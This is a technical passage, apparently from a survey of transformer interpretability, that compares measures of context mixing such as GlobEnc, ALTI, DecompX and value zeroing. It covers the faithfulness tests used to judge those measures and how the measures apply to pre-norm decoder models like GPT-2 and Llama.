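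Counting the residual connection as a fixed half lowers the correlation between attention weights and gradient scores on SST-2 from −0.11 to −0.24. Abnar and Zuidema found a weakly positive correlation on film reviews, but they used DistilBERT and a different gradient score.

Giving the weights a measured residual takes more work, since weights and vectors have no common unit. Modarressi and colleagues calculated each token's mixing ratio from GlobEnc's parts, removed the token's attention to itself, and scaled its other attention weights to add up to the mixing ratio. The token itself received the remainder. This raised the correlation on SST-2 from −0.24 to 0.19, still far below GlobEnc's 0.77. A realistic residual share is therefore not enough if attention weights still decide how the context's share is divided. (The two measures do not give the context exactly the same total, because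 only the mixing ratio lets context vectors cancel.)

Including both normalizations adds only 0.04 on SST-2, 0.03 on MNLI and 0.06 on HateXplain to the result with the residual connection alone. The SST-2 gain is unlikely to be chance, because it is averaged over 872 validation sentences and the standard deviation across individual examples is about 0.12. But it is small compared with the gains from vector length and the measured residual.

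BERT-large and ELECTRA-base, an encoder trained on a different task, show the same pattern. Adding both normalizations raises the correlation on SST-2 from 0.77 to 0.83 in BERT-large and from 0.54 to 0.64 in ELECTRA. GlobEnc has the highest correlation of the eight measures for all three models on all three tasks. With only the first normalization, the correlation is between −0.35 and 0.08 in all nine cases.

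Including the residual connection and the normalizations helps much only when the layers are combined. In the last layer of BERT-base, the [CLS] contributions correlate with saliency at 0.40 for norms alone, 0.41 with the residual connection and 0.41 with both normalizations as well. After rollout, which combines the layers, the correlations are 0.44, 0.73 and 0.77. This fits the earlier argument that a residual connection can change the ranking of the other tokens only across layers.

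Most of the token ranking is set halfway through the model, where GlobEnc's correlation is already 0.74. Modarressi and colleagues infer that BERT identifies the decisive tokens in its first few layers. They add that the model's decision can still change in later layers, even if the ranking stays the same.

Saliency is itself an estimate of what a model relies on, so a correlation of 0.77 means that two methods largely agree, and they could share some errors. Using gradients directly would take much longer, because gradient-times-input gives only one score per input token, and a map of how every token contributes to every other requires many more gradients. Computing such maps for 256 SST-2 examples took about two hours, while all the measures based on weights and norms together took five seconds.

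### The collapse after the first normalization

The most surprising result in the table is the fall from 0.73 to −0.21 when the measure includes the first normalization but not the second. The model performs this first normalization, so one might expect including it to improve the estimate.

Modarressi and colleagues used the slow gradient maps to check whether multiplying the layers' matrices caused the fall. These maps adapt Brunner and colleagues' Hidden Token Attribution by multiplying each gradient by the layer's input vector. The measure with only the first normalization also agreed much less with the gradient maps in single layers than the measures with both normalizations or neither did, so the problem exists before any matrices are multiplied.

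The gradient maps cover the whole layer, from its input to its final output, including the second normalization. Poor agreement with them shows that the attention block's contributions are a bad substitute for the whole layer's. It isn't evidence against those contributions as a measurement of the block's own output, so the average mixing ratio of 18.8% in BERT-base remains valid for the block. The mistake is to feed the block's matrices into rollout as if the next layer received the block's output directly.

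Modarressi and colleagues looked for the cause in outlier dimensions, which are coordinates where a model's normalization weights or vectors have values far from those in the other coordinates. Kovaleva, Kulshreshtha and colleagues searched for them in the normalization that ends each layer in *BERT Busters* (2021). They counted a dimension as an outlier only if both its γ and its β were at least three standard deviations from the mean in at least half of the layers.

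BERT-base has two such coordinates out of 768, numbers 308 and 381. When Kovaleva and colleagues set γ and β to zero at both coordinates in all 12 layers, a change to only 48 parameters, the loss in predicting masked words rose from 2.30 to 4.53. Doing the same to random pairs of coordinates raised it only to 2.31. In models already fine-tuned for a task, disabling the two outliers lowered accuracy by 20.8 percentage points on SST-2 and 27.9 on MNLI. When they disabled the outliers before fine-tuning, accuracy fell by only 1.7 and 1.4 points, so fine-tuning can largely compensate for their absence.

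The weights in these coordinates can be unusually large or small. In layer 11, γ in the final normalization averages 0.82, but it is 1.67 in coordinate 308 and 0.19 in coordinate 381. Both coordinates are also outliers in the first normalization.

One extreme coordinate can dominate a vector's length. Suppose 767 coordinates of a vector are 1 and the last is 30. The last coordinate supplies 54% of the squared length. If γ doubles it and leaves the others unchanged, its share rises to 82%, and the length depends little on the rest of the vector.

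Real BERT vectors do have such values. Luo, Kulmizev and Mao (2020), in *Positional Artefacts Propagate Through Masked Language Model Embeddings*, found that a single coordinate held the smallest value in 96.6% of BERT-base's token vectors. This was coordinate 557, not 308 or 381, perhaps because they used a different released copy of the model. Kovaleva and colleagues note that the positions of the outliers vary between copies. In the higher layers, the vectors of unrelated words normally point in similar directions, but most of that similarity disappeared when Luo and colleagues set the outliers to zero.

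The origin of the outliers is less clear. Luo and colleagues link them to the position vectors in the model's input, partly because a RoBERTa model that they trained without position vectors had no outliers. But that model predicted words very poorly, with a perplexity of 354 compared with 4.3 for a normal one (lower is better), so it may have failed to develop many features of a working model. *Outliers Dimensions that Disrupt Transformers Are Driven by Frequency* (2022) reports that the size of the values in coordinates 308 and 381 is related to how common a token is in the training text and to how much attention it receives. If these coordinates dominate the lengths, a norm-based measure could partly rank tokens by frequency instead of importance to the task. That might contribute to the collapse, although the GlobEnc experiments do not test it.

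Modarressi and colleagues found that the outlier weights of the two normalizations have strong negative correlations. Where γ is unusually high in one, it tends to be unusually low in the other. They "speculate" that the outliers partly cancel when a measure includes both normalizations. If so, a measure that stops after the first would include the distortion but not its correction.

The explanation is plausible, and the invented example with reversed scaling shows how it could work. But the evidence for it is a correlation between weights, calculated over few coordinates per layer. In the final normalization of BERT-base's layers, for instance, only 4 to 24 values of γ are more than three standard deviations from the mean. A direct test, which *GlobEnc* does not include, would keep only the first normalization and calculate lengths without the outlier coordinates. If the outliers cause the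 collapse, the correlation with saliency should return to about 0.73.

The method of scoring the parts probably matters too. Ferrando and colleagues' score also stops after the first normalization but uses absolute values instead of squares. In *DecompX*, Modarressi and colleagues found that this score identified important words in SST-2 better than GlobEnc did.

### The cost of omitting the feed-forward network

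GlobEnc's remaining gap is the feed-forward network. In their study of feed-forward blocks, Kobayashi and colleagues included the network by splitting its non-linear function among the tokens. Let z be one of the 3,072 numbers that enter the function φ, and let z_j be token j's contribution to it. Their method, integrated gradients, increases all contributions together from zero to their full size and adds up the effect of each along the way:

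credit of token j = z_j ∫₀¹ φ′(tz) dt = z_j φ(z) / z

The last step holds because φ(0) = 0. In the example with contributions of 3 and −2, z and φ(z) are both 1, so the tokens get credits of 3 and −2, which add up to φ(z).

DecompX multiplies each contribution by the same fraction, φ(z)/z. The formula shows that this gives the same split at this step as the method of Kobayashi and colleagues, apart from the treatment of biases, although they call DecompX's method a coarse linear approximation and their own free of approximation. Both methods give an exact total, but how they divide it among the tokens is a convention. Another established rule, the Shapley value, averages each token's effect over every order in which the contributions could be added. It would give the two tokens 2 and −1, which also add to 1.

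With this split, Kobayashi and colleagues followed the contributions of all token pairs through the second half of the layer. In BERT-base, the feed-forward network changed the order of these contributions most in layer 3 and layers 9 to 11. Adding the second residual connection and normalization to the measure mostly restored the order from before the network. As described earlier, the residual vector is usually much longer than the network's output, and γ₂ tends to be small in the coordinates where that output is largest. The order was also mostly restored in GPT-2. Leaving out the network therefore changes the measured contributions less than its immediate effect on them would suggest.

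Some of what the network does is still relevant to context mixing. It strengthens contributions between pieces of the same word, between words in a fixed expression such as "soap opera", and between repeated words. In the sentence "Tokyo is the capital of [MASK]", the network in BERT's last layer increases the contribution of "Tokyo" to the masked position. Frequent co-occurrence explains little of this strengthening, as the correlation between the two is only 0.06 to 0.14.

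These results are hard to reconcile with the collapse after the first normalization. If a complete layer leaves the order of contributions close to where the attention block left it, the block's matrices should work almost as well in rollout as GlobEnc's. The discrepancy may arise because Kobayashi and colleagues compared ranks, whereas rollout depends on sizes. A token's row could change from (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) to (0.8, 0.15, 0.05) without any change in rank. Over 12 such layers, the path that never leaves the token would have a weight of 7% instead of 0.02%. The experiments also used different models, since Kobayashi and colleagues studied BERT before fine-tuning. Measuring both sizes and ranks after each normalization in the same model could settle the question.

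Modarressi and colleagues measured the cost of the omission more directly in *DecompX*. They replaced the tokens that a measure ranked highest with [MASK] and recorded how far the probability of the model's original prediction fell, averaged over different numbers of masked tokens. A larger fall means that the measure found more important tokens. The table gives the results with and without the feed-forward network. (QNLI asks whether a sentence contains the answer to a question.)

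| Task | GlobEnc | GlobEnc with feed-forward network | DecompX without feed-forward network | DecompX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 0.307 | 0.326 | 0.494 | 0.627 |
| MNLI | 0.498 | 0.533 | 0.601 | 0.703 |
| QNLI | 0.342 | 0.354 | 0.452 | 0.453 |
| HateXplain | 0.401 | 0.406 | 0.546 | 0.612 |

Adding the network to GlobEnc improves the result on every task, by at most 0.035. The network matters more in DecompX, except on QNLI, where removing it makes almost no difference. GlobEnc reduces each part's vector to its length before combining the layers, so it loses any change in direction. DecompX passes the whole vectors on to the next layer and finally to the classifier, where a change in direction can raise or lower the score for a class.

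## Testing the measures against what the model relies on

Modarressi and colleagues judged GlobEnc by its agreement with gradients, but a year later they judged DecompX by how much predictions worsen when [MASK] replaces important tokens. Both tests assess faithfulness, which is how well a contribution score matches what the model relies on. Nobody can observe this directly, so every test uses a measurable substitute, usually gradients, the effect of removing tokens, words that must decide the answer, or probing, which checks what information a vector contains. These substitutes often rank the same measures differently.

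### Are gradients a fair standard?

A gradient measures only how the output responds to tiny changes in a token's input vector. Removing a word is a large change, and the model may respond to it quite differently. For example, if "great" and "amusing" both make a review clearly favourable, the output may have levelled off, so a small change to either word's vector barely affects it.

There are also several ways to turn a gradient into one number per token, and they give different results. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (Arras, Puri and colleagues, 2025) compared two of them on about 29,000 natural sentences in which a verb has to agree with its subject. A method scored 1 for ranking the true subject first, 1/2 for second, 1/3 for third, and so on. In BERT-base, ranking tokens by the size of the gradient scored 0.718 on average, compared with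 0.316 for gradient-times-input and 0.149 for random ranking. In Llama-3.2-1B, the size of the gradient scored only 0.366, barely above the 0.326 for random ranking.

Arras and colleagues summed the signed products of gradient and input, whereas the GlobEnc test took the length of the vector of products, so their low figure for BERT doesn't apply directly to that test. *DecompX* reports experiments with the length-based version. When Modarressi and colleagues masked the tokens that gradient-times-input ranked highest, the probability of the original SST-2 prediction fell by an average of 0.310, compared with 0.307 for GlobEnc's ranking.

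GlobEnc is thus about as good at this task as the standard it was compared with. A measure that identified important tokens much better than gradient-times-input would have to give different results, and a test based on agreement would penalize those differences. A high correlation with gradients is good evidence that a measure requiring less compute can replace one requiring more, but weak evidence that either is right.

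### Removing tokens

Removal tests change the input and observe the prediction. Comprehensiveness measures how far the probability of the predicted class falls when the most important tokens are gone. If f(x) is the probability for the full text, Ferrando and colleagues define it as

comprehensiveness = (1 / (|B| + 1)) Σ_{k in B} (f(x) − f(x without its top k%))

where B contains the percentages 0, 5, 10, 20 and 50, and |B| is 5. Suppose the probability is 0.95 for the full text and 0.90, 0.75, 0.55 and 0.35 after the four real removals. The drops add up to 1.25, and dividing by six gives 0.208. Higher is better.

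Sufficiency does the reverse, keeping only the top k% of tokens and removing the rest. If the kept tokens are enough for the model to reach its original prediction, the probability of that prediction hardly falls, so a smaller drop is better. A measure can do well on one test and badly on the other. For example, if a review contains ten favourable words, any two may be enough to preserve the prediction, but removing those two may barely change it because eight remain.

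The main weakness of both tests is that deleting words leaves fragments unlike the model's training text. The prediction may then change because the input is unusual rather than because the model lost evidence. In the DecompX experiments, Modarressi and colleagues reduced this problem by replacing words with [MASK], a token used in BERT's training. They also trained new BERT models on only the top-ranked tokens. Such a model can adapt to fragments, but it can also learn to use words that the original model did not rely on.

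Blank-out, which replaces one token at a time, changes the text less but can miss words that support the same prediction. In Modarressi and colleagues' example, "The movie was great and amusing", removing either adjective alone may leave the prediction unchanged, so both would seem unimportant.

### ALTI: distance to the output

ALTI (Aggregation of Layer-wise Token-to-token Interactions) uses rollout to combine Ferrando and colleagues' scores, which measure how close each part is to the attention block's output. Unlike length, these scores account for direction and give less weight to outlier dimensions.

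The table gives comprehensiveness (C) and sufficiency (S) for fine-tuned BERT models. IMDb contains long film reviews, and in the agreement task the model predicts whether a hidden verb is singular or plural. "Lengths" means norm-based contributions to the attention block's output, combined by rollout without the second normalization.

| Measure | SST-2 C | SST-2 S | IMDb C | IMDb S | Agreement C | Agreement S |
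|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rollout of attention weights | 0.074 | 0.270 | 0.090 | 0.185 | 0.108 | 0.292 |
| Lengths | 0.134 | 0.180 | 0.148 | 0.115 | 0.273 | 0.152 |
| GlobEnc | 0.174 | 0.125 | 0.207 | 0.117 | 0.251 | 0.178 |
| Gradient-times-input | 0.199 | 0.080 | 0.197 | 0.056 | 0.279 | 0.149 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.223 | 0.084 | 0.214 | 0.060 | 0.315 | 0.171 |
| ALTI | 0.317 | 0.044 | 0.308 | 0.031 | 0.372 | 0.088 |

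ALTI does best in every column. To see why, Ferrando and colleagues kept its distance rule but replaced absolute values with ordinary lengths. For BERT on SST-2, comprehensiveness was 0.134 with lengths alone, 0.300 with this version and 0.317 with full ALTI. Nearly all of the gain in BERT therefore comes from comparing each part with the output. Absolute values matter more in RoBERTa, where they raise comprehensiveness on IMDb from 0.203 to 0.266.

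Ferrando and colleagues also fine-tuned 10 BERT models that differed only in their random seed and checked whether each measure picked the same tokens as important in all of them. ALTI was more consistent than the gradient methods. This doesn't show that ALTI is better at identifying the tokens the models rely on, because a measure that always picked the longest words would be perfectly consistent.

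### Why the second normalization mattered in one test and not the other

In the GlobEnc experiments, adding the second normalization to a measure that already included the first raised its correlation with gradients on SST-2 from −0.21 to 0.77. When Ferrando and colleagues added the second normalization to ALTI, the removal test results on SST-2 hardly changed across their 10 BERT models.

The two experiments differ in both the scoring rule and the test. GlobEnc uses length, which is more sensitive than ALTI's absolute distances to the few coordinates where γ is extreme. But the scoring rule does not seem to be the whole explanation. Adding the second normalization turned a negative correlation into a strongly positive one, yet it changes comprehensiveness only modestly for the length-based measures in the table above: from 0.134 to 0.174 on SST-2, from 0.148 to 0.207 on IMDb, and from 0.273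 to 0.251 on the agreement task.

The choice of test probably explains much of the contrast. A rank correlation counts the order of all tokens equally, including the many that barely affect the prediction, while comprehensiveness depends mostly on whether the few decisive tokens are near the top. A measure could rank those few correctly and still order the rest very differently from gradients. Calculating ALTI's correlation with gradients, with and without the second normalization, would help separate the effect of the test from that of the scoring rule.

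Despite the dispute, including both normalizations is the safer choice for length-based measures, since it helped on two of the three tasks here and on every task in the gradient test.

### Value zeroing

ALTI and GlobEnc split a vector that the model has already computed. Value zeroing, the method from *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers*, instead sets one token's value vectors to zero, keeps the attention weights fixed, and measures the cosine distance between another token's original and altered outputs. These outputs come from the whole encoder layer, so the distance includes the effects of the feed-forward network and both normalizations.

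The residual connection also stays in place, so a token's score for itself covers only what it adds through attention, not the copied vector x_i. To show how much this matters, the table applies each measure to the attention block from the earlier four-dimensional example, without a feed-forward network, and scales the scores to sum to one.

| Measure | First context token | Second context token | Token itself |
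|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 12.1% | 12.1% | 75.7% |
| ALTI | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Value zeroing | 78.0% | 21.2% | 0.8% |

The two context vectors are equally long, but removing the first changes the output's direction more. The second points more nearly opposite to the output, so removing it mainly makes the output longer, a change that cosine distance does not measure.

Each of these rows describes the block accurately. Length and ALTI describe what the output consists of, which is mostly the token's copied vector. Value zeroing describes what attention changed, and the 78% is a share of a very small change, since the cosine distance for the first token is only 0.014. Scaling the scores to sum to one hides how small the change is. The scaled scores can compare context tokens with one another, but they can't replace the mixing ratio as a measure of how much context a block adds.

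### Cue words and the weight of the residual connection

To test value zeroing, the researchers used sentences in which grammar determines which word the model must rely on. In "The pictures of Martha [MASK] not disgust Anne", the choice between "do" and "does" depends on "pictures", the cue word. They fine-tuned the model on half of 4,276 such sentences and tested it on the other half, calculating the share of [MASK]'s scores that each measure gave to the cue word in each layer. Raw attention weights did worse than random scores. Norms did much better, and value zeroing did best of the context-mixing measures.

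Adding the residual connection to norms increases only [MASK]'s score for itself. This makes the total larger, so the cue's share falls, which made it look as if BERT did not use the cue. The cue's rank among the context tokens stays the same.

Counting the residual connection can sharply reduce the cue's share. Suppose the cue supplies 40% of the contribution from context. If context makes up 85% of the row, which is typical of attention alone in BERT, the cue's share is 0.34. If context makes up 25%, which is realistic for [MASK] with the residual connection included, the cue's share is 0.10. The researchers also used average precision, which depends only on rank, but this doesn't solve the problem. If [MASK] ranks first in its own row, a single cue token can rank second at best, for a score of 0.5.

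A fairer comparison would leave out each token's score for itself and rescale the other scores before looking for the cue. Norms would then give the same result with and without the residual connection. Any remaining difference between norms, GlobEnc, ALTI and value zeroing would reflect how they rank the context tokens.

### Probing and blank-out

The researchers next trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to tell from [MASK]'s vector in each layer whether the cue was singular or plural. They measured the result as compression. A singular-or-plural label takes one bit to write down without the vectors, and a compression of 2 means that the vectors halve the number of bits needed. In fine-tuned BERT, compression jumps from 1.52 to 1.72 at layer 4 and from 2.03 to 2.45 at layer 9. Value zeroing gave the cue more weight in the same two layers.

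The next table shows the rank correlation across layers between compression and the share each measure gives the cue. It also shows how well each measure's ranking of tokens, after rollout through the whole model, matches blank-out.

| Measure | Probing, pre-trained | Probing, fine-tuned | Blank-out, pre-trained | Blank-out, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | 0.10 | 0.08 | −0.10 | −0.07 |
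| Norms | 0.52 | 0.56 | 0.19 | 0.14 |
| Norms with residual connection | −0.35 | −0.24 | 0.03 | −0.05 |
| Norms with residual connection and first normalization | 0.12 | 0.17 | −0.08 | −0.17 |
| GlobEnc | −0.01 | −0.12 | −0.01 | −0.09 |
| ALTI | −0.01 | −0.12 | 0.17 | 0.19 |
| Value zeroing | 0.65 | 0.64 | 0.26 | 0.31 |

The two measures differ only in [MASK]'s score for itself, so the drop from 0.52 to −0.35 in the probing column must come entirely from that score. The drop reflects how the residual connection's share varies with depth, and isn't evidence about whether norms identify the right word. GlobEnc and ALTI also count the residual connection, so their near-zero correlations may not show whether they identify the right word either.

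Value zeroing's lead over plain norms is also uncertain. BERT has only 12 layers, and two unrelated rankings of 12 items have a correlation above 0.5 or below -0.5 about one time in ten. Compression also rises steadily with depth, so any score that rises with depth will correlate with it.

Probing is also a flawed test of mixing because a probe measures the information a vector has accumulated, while a mixing score measures what one layer adds. If layer 4 brought all the necessary information into the [MASK] vector, the probe would still succeed at later layers even if they mixed in nothing. Comparing mixing scores with the increase in compression from one layer to the next would be a better test, so the jumps at layers 4 and 9 are the best evidence in the study.

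This also explains why gradient-times-input has a correlation of −0.96 with probing in the pre-trained model. The researchers conclude that gradients are unreliable for single layers, but they took the gradient with respect to the vectors at each layer. That gradient measures where the decisive information is at that depth. Once the cue's information has reached [MASK], the vector at the cue's own position matters less to the prediction, so its gradient should shrink as the probe improves.

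All the blank-out correlations are low, even for value zeroing. In these sentences one word largely decides the answer. In one example, replacing "pictures" lowered the probability of the correct verb by 0.99. The rank correlation therefore depends mostly on the ranking of the other words, which hardly affect the answer.

The blank-out and gradient tests also disagree about the residual connection. Including it lowered the correlation of norms with blank-out from 0.19 to 0.03, but in the GlobEnc experiments it raised the correlation with gradients from 0.44 to 0.73. The tests used different models and tasks, with GlobEnc examining the [CLS] vector of fine-tuned classifiers and the blank-out test examining [MASK] in grammar sentences. GlobEnc also did not scale its rows to sum to one before rollout. Neither result settles what the residual connection contributes to a good ranking.

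### What DecompX gains from the classifier

DecompX did better than GlobEnc on all four tasks in the previous section. The next table adds three comparisons from the same masking test, where a larger fall in probability is better.

| Measure | SST-2 | MNLI | QNLI | HateXplain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALTI | 0.416 | 0.515 | 0.355 | 0.469 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.340 | 0.579 | 0.381 | 0.445 |
| DecompX without classifier | 0.288 | 0.591 | 0.380 | 0.435 |
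| DecompX | 0.627 | 0.703 | 0.453 | 0.612 |

Integrated gradients did better than ALTI on MNLI and QNLI, although ALTI did best in every comparison in Ferrando and colleagues' paper. SST-2 was the only task the two studies shared, and Ferrando and colleagues deleted tokens instead of masking them. ALTI's advantage therefore doesn't hold for every combination of task and method of removing tokens.

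DecompX has a clear lead, but much of it comes from passing the token parts through the classifier on top of BERT. When Modarressi and colleagues skipped that step and ranked tokens by the length of their parts in the final [CLS] vector, the result on SST-2 fell from 0.627 to 0.288, below GlobEnc's 0.307. The classifier supplies the sign of each contribution. In a review that the model classifies as favourable, the word "dull" may add a long vector to [CLS], but masking it would raise the model's confidence in that label. Ranking by length places the word high, which lowers the measure's score.

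Including the classifier obviously improves explanations of a prediction, but the version without it is more relevant for measuring context mixing, because information that counts against the predicted class has still entered the vector. The version without it does better than GlobEnc on MNLI (0.591 against 0.498), only slightly better on QNLI and HateXplain, and no better on SST-2.

DecompX also does best in tests that keep only the top tokens. With 10% of the tokens left, accuracy on SST-2 fell from 92.9% by 2.6 points for DecompX, 7.3 for the next best measure based on vectors and 15.6 for the best gradient method. New models trained on the top 20% of tokens scored 92.2 with tokens selected using DecompX, 88.3 with ALTI and 72.4 with GlobEnc.

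Value zeroing did poorly when Modarressi and colleagues combined its scores across layers by rollout and tested it on RoBERTa with SST-2 and MNLI. They attribute its earlier success to the blank-out test, which misses interactions because it blanks one word at a time. That objection is weaker for agreement sentences, which are designed to have a single decisive cue. They also acknowledge a possible mismatch, since they used fine-tuned classifiers while the original study had models fill in a missing word. Value zeroing may be better at showing which word one layer uses than at explaining a whole classification.

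### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

More recent studies mostly use models that generate text, and they don't agree on a best method. *DePass* (Hong, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) tracks each token's contribution through all the layers of Llama models, much as DecompX does for BERT. In a 13-billion-parameter model, it had higher comprehensiveness than rollout and three gradient methods on factual questions and on sentences that require the right person's name. All the methods had about the same sufficiency, with the attention-based ones slightly ahead.

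Arras and colleagues compared decomposition methods on their subject-verb sentences. ALTI-Logit extends ALTI by splitting the model's prediction score among the input tokens. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) passes that score backwards through the network in proportion to each part's contribution, holding attention weights fixed. A variant, AttnLRP, also assigns some of the score to the queries and keys that produced those weights. The table shows the average reciprocal of the true subject's rank.

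| Method | BERT-base | GPT-2 small | Llama-3.2-1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALTI-Logit | not tested | 0.808 | 0.623 |
| LRP | 0.637 | 0.706 | 0.533 |
| AttnLRP | 0.705 | 0.634 | 0.814 |
| Random scores | 0.149 | 0.360 | 0.326 |

AttnLRP does worst of the three methods on GPT-2 but best on Llama, and Arras and colleagues cannot explain why. The result matters for GlobEnc, ALTI and DecompX because they all treat attention weights as given. If a token's main effect in Llama is to direct attention to other tokens, a method that uses only value vectors will miss that effect.

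The same study found an error in an earlier agreement test of ALTI-Logit. In the earlier test, the first subject in each sentence was labeled as the right answer, even when it belonged to a different verb. ALTI-Logit scored about 0.60 for GPT-2 small in that test, compared with 0.81 in the new one.

Some removal tests are flawed because they remove more text for some methods than for others. Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, examined a test that keeps each token with a probability equal to its score. On long film reviews, random scores kept an average of 80 words and value zeroing kept 8. Random scores got 0.132 for sufficiency and value zeroing got 0.032, so value zeroing looked worse than chance.

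Huang and Chan correct this by raising all of a method's scores to the same power, chosen so that every method keeps the same expected share. For example, scores of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 average 0.5, but their squares average 0.36. They repeated the test for shares from 5% to 95% on a Llama and a Mistral model. With this correction, value zeroing beat random scores for sufficiency on both models (0.495 against 0.427 and 0.463 against 0.365).

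Attention weights from the last layer did almost as well, at 0.493 and 0.461, and no method was clearly best. For comprehensiveness, value zeroing was slightly above random on one model and slightly below on the other, where a single dataset lowered its average. Most methods beat random scores only when more than half the words remained. The large differences between measures in BERT therefore may not hold for these models.

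*FrugalPrompt* (Raiyan, Ishmam and colleagues, 2025) used GlobEnc and DecompX scores from BERT to shorten prompts for Llama 3. With half the tokens kept, the 8-billion-parameter model classified 92.1% of texts correctly using GlobEnc's selection and 86.8% using DecompX's. On reasoning problems, DecompX's selection worked better. Because these results depend on which words help Llama 3, they don't test which words BERT relied on and are no evidence against DecompX's faithfulness.

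### Choosing a test

The right test depends on the claim that a researcher wants to make.

| Claim | Suitable test | What the test can miss |
|---|---|---|
| The prediction relies on these words | Remove groups of words and compare with random groups of the same size | Special tokens, which usually stay in the text |
| This layer brings information from one token to another | Cue words, with a change to value vectors in that layer | Effects on where attention goes |
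| A vector contains certain information by this layer | Probing | Whether the model uses the information |
| A cheap measure can stand in for gradients | Correlation with gradients | Errors that both share |

None of these tests checks a total such as the 18.8% average mixing ratio in BERT-base. They only compare tokens, and a measure can rank tokens correctly while greatly overstating or understating how much context a block adds. To check the total, a researcher could confirm that the parts add up to the real output, then set the value vectors of all other tokens to zero at once and measure how much the output changes.

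It's best to test a ranking of tokens by removing words in at least two ways, such as deleting them and replacing them with [MASK], and to repeat the test on several training runs. A measure has probably failed if it does no better than random scores when the same number of words is removed, or if its advantage disappears when the words are replaced differently. If a measure does much worse on the test once it includes the residual connection, the researcher should first leave out each token's score for itself and test again. If the drop remains, the problem is in how the measure ranks the other tokens.

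## Applying the measure to pre-norm and decoder models

GPT-2 and most later language models differ from BERT in two ways that affect the mixing ratio. They are pre-norm, which changes the formula. They are also decoders, which generate text from left to right, so a token can take in context only from the tokens before it.

### Splitting a pre-norm block

A pre-norm attention block computes

x̃_i = x_i + ATTN(LN(x_i), LN(X))

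where LN(X) contains the normalized vectors of all tokens. Source token j therefore adds the vector

a_j = Σ_h α_ij^h f^h(LN(x_j))

The token's own part is x_i + a_i, and the mixing ratio is

r_i = ‖Σ_{j≠i} a_j‖ / (‖Σ_{j≠i} a_j‖ + ‖x_i + a_i‖)

This split is simpler than the post-norm one because each normalization acts on a single token's vector, so nothing has to be divided among tokens. If the attention weights stay fixed, removing a context token subtracts exactly a_j from the output. The standard deviation needs to be frozen only when following the parts into a later normalization, such as the final one in GPT-2, where Baroni and colleagues found large errors. The vector β now passes through the value matrices and acts like a value bias, with every token supplying the same vector scaled by its attention weight.

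The standard deviation cancels out of the post-norm ratio but not the pre-norm ratio, because layer normalization divides attention's input by it while the residual connection passes x_i on unscaled. If every vector entering the block doubles in length, attention receives the same normalized vectors and produces the same output, but x_i is twice as long. In the earlier four-dimensional example, x_i was (2, −2, 0, 0) and the ratio before normalization was 21.4%. With the same attention output, doubling x_i lowers the ratio to 12.5%, and doubling x_i again lowers the ratio to 6.8%.

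### Growth of the residual vector

In a pre-norm model, each attention and feed-forward component adds its output to the residual vector, and no normalization shortens the sum. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, explain why later layers tend to change this vector less. Before training, all components produce outputs of about the same length because normalization gives their inputs the same scale. Training could compensate by enlarging the weights in later layers, but most models are trained with weight decay, which discourages large weights.

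Suppose x_i starts with a length of 10, and every component adds a vector of length 10 at right angles to the current sum. After k additions the length is 10√(1 + k). If all of attention's output comes from context, the ratio falls as follows:

| Layer | Earlier additions | Length of x_i | Length of summed context | Mixing ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 50% |
| 5 | 8 | 30 | 10 | 25% |
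| 13 | 24 | 50 | 10 | 17% |
| 25 | 48 | 70 | 10 | 12.5% |
| 41 | 80 | 90 | 10 | 10% |

The fall is meaningful because the next component normalizes the sum before processing it. As the rest of the vector grows, a context vector of fixed length makes up a smaller share of that component's input.

The next normalization also subtracts the mean and multiplies by γ, which can change the relative sizes of contributions. In their study of feed-forward blocks, Kobayashi and colleagues therefore measured GPT-2's contributions again after the normalization that precedes the feed-forward network. One minus the rank correlation between the contributions before and after this normalization averaged 0.38 over the layers, compared with 0.27 for the normalization that ends each BERT-base layer. A pre-norm ratio calculated at the residual addition is exact for the block's output, but it can differ considerably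 from one calculated on the next component's input.

### What causal masking changes

In a decoder, a causal mask sets the attention weights on later tokens to zero. The first token can attend only to itself, so its mixing ratio is zero in every layer. The number of possible sources of context grows with position, from one for the second token to 99 for the hundredth.

The causal mask in decoders makes averages more sensitive to text length. If each token spreads its attention evenly over itself and the tokens before it, the average weight on other tokens is 71% in a 10-token text and 95% in a 100-token text. Without the mask, the figures would be 90% and 99%. Comparing a decoder with BERT therefore requires texts of the same length, and reporting the ratio by position also helps.

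If a decoder model starts every text with the same marker token, the marker's vector at each layer is the same for every text, because the marker cannot attend to later tokens. The vector therefore contains no information about the text, but later tokens often give it a large attention weight, and the mixing ratio counts whatever it adds as context. Calculating the ratio with and without the marker's contribution would show how much the marker affects it.

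Causal masking simplifies rollout in one respect. Information that leaves a token's position can move only to later positions, so it never returns. A token's share in its own final vector is therefore the product of its own shares at each layer.

### Measurements in GPT-style models

*Entropy- and Distance-Based Predictors From GPT-2 Attention Patterns Predict Reading Times* (2022) applied the norm-based decomposition, including the residual connection and layer normalization, to GPT-2. Predictors based on GPT-2's attention patterns helped predict how long people take to read a word, beyond what the word's improbability under the model explains. This result is evidence that the patterns contain useful information, but it doesn't measure how much context a block adds.

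*Information Flow Routes* (2024) treats a language model as a graph in which the residual connection has its own edge alongside the edges from source tokens. It scores each head's vector separately and adds up the scores, so vectors from different heads cannot cancel as they can in the mixing ratio.

Csordás and colleagues made the closest measurement to a mixing ratio in a large decoder. Using 10 maths problems, they divided the length of attention's output by the length of x_i in every layer of Llama 3.1 70B. The result was fairly steady in the first half of the model, dropped sharply near the middle, and rose again only in the last few layers. Training evidently produces a different pattern from the smooth decline in the table above. Attention's output also includes what a token adds to itself, so this ratio is not exactly a mixing ratio.

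They also tested whether later tokens use what a layer adds, by skipping the layer at all positions up to a chosen point and measuring how much the computations at later positions changed. Skipping a layer in the second half of the model had almost no effect on later positions, except for a few layers at the very top. Yet the second-half layers were about as important as earlier ones for the prediction at the current position. The second half therefore seems to refine each token's own prediction more than it prepares information for other tokens.

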